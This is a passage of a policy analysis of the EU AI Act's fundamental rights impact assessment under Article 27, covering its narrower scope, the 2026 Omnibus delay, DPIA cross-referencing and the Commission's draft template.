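| A duty for public and private users | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and life and health insurance systems | Partly met |
| Clear parameters | Six elements and a template, but no criteria for judging an impact | Not met |
| Meaningful public summaries | Summaries from public authorities, with exceptions for policing and migration; none from private deployers | Partly met |
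| Participation of affected people | A suggestion in recital 96 | Not met |
| Independent public authorities | Notification of the results; access to documents on request | Partly met |
| Coordination with other assessments | The FRIA complements the DPIA | Met |
| A split between provider and deployer | The provider covers the intended purpose; the deployer covers its own use, if Article 27 applies to it | Partly met |

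### Four deployers under both texts

Suppose a city council wants to use an AI system to assess welfare claims, and its staff discover that the system often rejects people with no fixed address. Under Article 29a, the council would have had to consult claimants' representatives as far as possible and give them six weeks to reply. It also could not have used the system without a detailed plan to mitigate the problem, such as sending every claim without an address to a caseworker.

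Under Article 27, the council must still identify homeless claimants as a group at risk and describe the harm. It can then write that anyone wrongly refused may complain. After notifying the authority and entering a summary in the database, it can switch the system on. A conscientious council would probably add the caseworker anyway, but the Parliament's text would have put more pressure on a less careful one.

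A bank that scores loan applicants must make the assessment under Article 27, as it would have under the Parliament's Article 29a. Article 27 requires the bank to complete the six elements and notify the authority. The Parliament's version would also have required consultation, unless the bank was small enough to be exempt, and would have banned use of the system without a mitigation plan. The bank has no duty to publish a summary under Article 27, and generally would have had none under Article 29a.

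The difference is greatest for a private employer that screens CVs. Article 29a required it to carry out a full FRIA, whereas Article 27 requires one only if the employer also provides public services. In that case, the wording seems to cover all the employer's Annex III systems, so a private hospital might have to assess the same recruitment software that a supermarket could use without a FRIA. The supermarket must still follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them, and it will often need a DPIA. But none of these duties requires it to examine systematically which applicants the software might put at a disadvantage, and why.

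Both texts exempt critical infrastructure, so neither would have required an electricity grid operator to assess a system that helps run the supply. This holds even if the system decides which districts lose power first in a shortage, which could most harm people who depend on medical equipment at home. The exemption depends on how the system is used, so Article 27 still applies when an operator that is a public body buys software to screen CVs.

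### Is the shorter duty a lighter one?

Mantelero, one of the letter's organisers, attributes the narrower scope to pressure from the Council and the Commission. He argues that the cuts complicate compliance without creating a simplified FRIA. The text supports him on the central task, which is to name the specific risks of harm and decide what to do about them (the fourth and sixth elements). A deployer cannot do this sensibly without considering which rights are at stake, how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but Article 27 leaves out most of these steps. Some companies must also first work out whether they provide a public service, which the Parliament's draft did not require.

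Article 27 dropped the requirements that deployers run a consultation, assess the environmental impact and verify in writing that the use complies with fundamental rights law. The consultation alone could have delayed a project by six weeks. The presidency's description of the duty as light is fair for the procedure, but much less so for the thinking required.

There is also a case for limiting which deployers bear the duty. Wolters Kluwer had warned that many organisations lacked the skills for such an assessment, and thousands of poor assessments would protect nobody while adding to the authorities' work. A narrower duty would let the authorities concentrate on deployers with particular power over people. Someone claiming benefits cannot apply to a different council, and someone refused credit or health insurance may have few alternatives.

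This reasoning explains why councils, banks and insurers are in scope, but it makes a weaker case for leaving employers out. A rejected applicant can try another company, but if that company uses the same screening software, it may reject them for the same reason.

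## The 2026 delay, the link to data protection assessments and the draft template

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before then, an amending regulation came into force and postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, is part of a wider Commission programme to simplify EU law. It changed how a FRIA relates to a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but not which deployers need a FRIA or the six elements they must set out. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to fill in.

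### A delay of sixteen months or more

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The usual twenty-day wait would have run past the old starting date.

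Lawmakers gave their reasons for the delay in recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all late, so keeping to the original date risked a significant increase in costs. These reasons cover all the high-risk obligations, but the one about standards has little to do with the FRIA, because standards mainly help providers show that a system complies. Deployers lacked the AI Office's questionnaire, for which Article 27 sets no deadline, and in some countries they also lacked an authority to send it to.

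In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi and eight other organisations objected to the delay and called instead for timely guidance, usable compliance tools and properly funded authorities. This is a fair point for the FRIA, since the AI Office could have started on the questionnaire when the Act entered into force in August 2024. By the summer of 2026, though, keeping the date would have forced deployers to invent their own format and perhaps redo the work later.

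Some deployers will have much longer than sixteen months. The Act exempts systems that are on the market before the starting date, now 2 December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. Under Recital 39, once a provider has sold one unit, it can go on selling others of the same type and model under the exemption. The exemption seems to cover deployers as well as providers. If so, a bank could start using a credit-scoring system in 2029 without a FRIA if the first customer had bought the same system in 2027. EDRi warns that this gives providers a reason to hurry products onto the market before the deadline.

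Public authorities are not permanently exempt, but EDRi says they have until 2 August 2030 to comply for such systems. A city council that assesses welfare claims with older software therefore might not have to comply until nearly seven years after the academics published their letter.

### What the negotiators kept

According to ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), some industry actors proposed removing the FRIA altogether, and there was a risk during the negotiations that the DPIA would in effect replace it. EDRi reports the same pressure, but neither organisation names the companies or associations behind it.

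In *The FRIA in EU AI Act*, a summary of a journal article from 2026, the legal researcher Karathanasis sees the FRIA's survival as a sign of how much normative weight it has acquired. A less flattering explanation is that abolishing it would have saved most private companies little, because after the cuts of 2023 they didn't have to carry one out, whereas a later starting date helped every company with a high-risk system.

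The Omnibus also affects the FRIA indirectly. A provider can still release a system's deployers from the FRIA by judging that the system poses no significant risk. The Commission wanted to stop registering these decisions in the EU database. The Parliament and the Council kept the registration, but ECNL points out that entries will no longer include the provider's justification or the countries where the system is available.

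Equality bodies and similar authorities can no longer request documents directly, as the 2024 text allowed. They must now request them through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. EDRi expects this to slow their work. The change may matter less for a FRIA than for other documents, because the market surveillance authority should already hold the completed questionnaire. These bodies also keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

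### Referring to a DPIA is optional

Under the 2024 wording, if a DPIA already met one of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA had to "complement" the DPIA. The Omnibus replaced that sentence, so in the same situation the deployer now "may" either "include cross-references to the relevant sections of that data protection impact assessment" or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA.

Karathanasis describes this change as "mandatory cross-referencing", while EDRi and ECNL both write that the text allows it. The published regulation confirms EDRi and ECNL's reading, since a deployer can still write a self-contained FRIA. Its only "shall" on this point applies to the AI Office, whose template must, where relevant, "give deployers the possibility" of referring to a DPIA. This requirement may be the source of the misreading.

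The wording also allows a deployer to refer to its DPIA only for an obligation that the DPIA already meets, and only while conducting a FRIA, so the deployer cannot submit the DPIA under a new title. Suppose a council's DPIA describes how staff process welfare claims but does not cover claimants with no fixed address. The council can refer to that description in its FRIA, but it must still write the part about those claimants.

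EDRi worries that deployers will ignore this limit. A deployer could claim that its DPIA covers everything and carry out only part of the FRIA, or none of it. No authority has to approve a FRIA before the deployer uses the system, so the claim might go unchallenged for years. EDRi adds that DPIA methods do not necessarily match Article 27, for example in how they identify affected groups or examine the setting where an organisation will use the system.

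Cross-references also create a practical problem, because the market surveillance authority may not have the DPIA that the deployer cites. The AI Office could solve this by asking deployers to attach the sections they cite.

ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, cited the old paragraph when it told the Commission that a DPIA cannot replace a FRIA. The new wording removes that argument. The conclusion still holds, but it now depends on the limits just described and on the basic duty in the article's first paragraph.

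The main argument for the change is that it avoids duplicate work. A council's DPIA will usually record what the system is for, whose data it processes and how staff use the results. Writing this out again makes nobody safer, and the time saved could go into thinking about harms. Even the critics accept this. ECNL had recommended cross-references in its own guide to FRIAs, and EDRi sees no problem where the DPIA actually covers the point. Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities took a similar line on the Omnibus as a whole in January 2026, supporting easing the Act's practical difficulties as long as this did not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

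DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is a Catalan example of a combined document. The organisation describes its project and its AI system once, then determines separately whether it needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. Merging the two assessments removes repetition, but the template is still 64 pages long.

### The Commission's draft questionnaire

The Commission's AI Office drew up the draft template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, describes it as a set of questions that follow the structure of Article 27(1), the paragraph with the six elements. An accompanying explanatory notice gives guidance on points such as which deployers need a FRIA, when they must carry it out, and how their duty relates to the provider's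 obligations. Guidance on who needs a FRIA would be particularly welcome to private companies that cannot tell whether they provide a public service.

The Commission says deployers will have to use the final template both to prepare the FRIA and to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27(3) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, already requires deployers to use the template for the notification. The Commission also plans an automated version on its online information platform for the Act.

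Compulsory use makes the choice of questions more important. Authorities will be able to compare one bank's answers with another's, and deployers will find it harder to leave out an awkward subject that the form covers. But few deployers are likely to examine anything beyond the form's questions.

Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers that will be subject to Article 27 to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it may select a balanced mix of sectors, uses, sizes and countries. The test should reveal confusing questions, but it will probably show less about how the template works for reluctant deployers, because volunteers are likely to be better prepared than most. The people these systems affect have no role in the test and can take part only through the consultation.

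The timetable is still tight. After the consultation closes, the AI Office will have less than eleven months to revise the template and build the online tool before the duty starts.

### Ways to judge an impact

In April 2025, ENNHRI made ten recommendations for the template and for FRIAs generally. The Commission has followed the one on public consultation, and the explanatory notice partly meets another, which called for guidance alongside the questionnaire. ENNHRI wanted that guidance to explain what the different rights involve and give examples of how AI can interfere with them. In its announcement, the Commission mentions guidance on the scope and timing of the duty but does not say whether the notice explains how to judge an impact.

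That was the first of the letter's four demands. To meet it, ENNHRI asked the Commission to base the benchmarks on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the case law of both European courts. It said deployers should rank risks mainly by severity, which under the UN's principles on business and human rights covers how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. Likelihood should count for less, so that a very severe but improbable harm still gets priority.

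ENNHRI also wanted the template to include "zero questions" about whether the deployer should use AI at all, which it took from a Council of Europe method called HUDERIA. The deployer would have to consider whether an AI system is the most appropriate solution, whether the deployer has looked at alternatives without automation, and what would happen without the system. ENNHRI cites an assessment in Rotterdam which concluded that a fraud detection system should not be used, because of doubts about its transparency and legality. None of the six elements in Article 27 directly covers whether to use AI at all. Including the question would at least make a deployer write down why it went ahead, though it would not restore the Parliament's ban on using a system without a mitigation plan.

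The letter's organisers have continued to work on methods since Mantelero outlined a model template in 2024. In May 2025 the Brussels Privacy Hub, ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights held a workshop at CPDP, a privacy conference, with Malgieri as one of two hosts. According to CPDP's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the AI Act*, they planned to present a draft method meant to inform the AI Office's template. Participants would test whether the method helped deployers measure the severity and likelihood of an impact. The programme lists the AI Office as a participant. However, the Commission credits only the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights with input into the draft template, so it is unclear whether the workshop influenced it.

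A year later Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offered a full method with questionnaires and a case study. He wrote it for the Commission's research department, as advice for scientists who apply for EU funding and for the experts who review the ethics of their projects. The trade journalist Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains how it works. The assessor takes each right separately and rates the risk to it as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on four things:

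- how likely the harm is;
- how many people it could reach;
- how serious it would be;
- how hard it would be to put right.

The method rates each right separately and does not turn the ratings into numbers or average them. In the welfare example, the council might find a low risk to privacy and a very high risk to the equal treatment of homeless claimants. An average would make the system look moderately risky and hide the serious problem. The ratings still depend on judgement, and two careful assessors could disagree about whether a risk is high or very high. But they would be disagreeing about a specific rating, which Article 27 does not require assessors to give.

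This is the most detailed answer any of the organisers has given to the letter's call for clear parameters. It has little legal weight, since the note states that it is not official EU guidance and is written for researchers rather than banks or councils. It is also older than its date suggests. Rijo found that the author last consulted the cited websites between January and May 2024, and that the note does not mention the Omnibus.

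Other bodies have produced their own tools. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each right affected, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). Karathanasis nevertheless finds that there is no agreed method for measuring impact across the full range of fundamental rights, and that many organisations lack the expertise to assess rights other than data protection and non-discrimination. A compulsory template with clear criteria could settle the method. It could do less about expertise, so ENNHRI wanted the template to require input from someone with knowledge of fundamental rights in each assessment. ENNHRI feared that organisations would save effort by leaving FRIAs entirely to their data protection officers, and the new cross-references make that more tempting.

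### Consultation and publication

Karathanasis also criticises the Act for requiring so little participation by the people affected. ENNHRI had asked the Commission to require meaningful engagement throughout the process, with particular attention to people at risk of marginalisation. The AI Office cannot use a questionnaire to create a duty that Article 27 does not contain, but it could ask deployers whom they consulted and what changed as a result. A council that had consulted nobody would then have to tell the authority so. The structure of Article 27(1) does not prompt such a question, so the AI Office would have to add it.

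ENNHRI recommended publishing FRIA findings in public registers, with narrow exceptions for matters such as trade secrets and national security. It based this on the right to an effective remedy. A person refused a loan can hardly challenge the bank's system, or make much use of the bank's complaint mechanisms, without knowing what the system does and which risks the bank had identified.

The AI Office cannot use the template to make private deployers publish their findings, because the Act does not require them to. The template could still include a short summary written for the public, which a bank or insurer could choose to publish.
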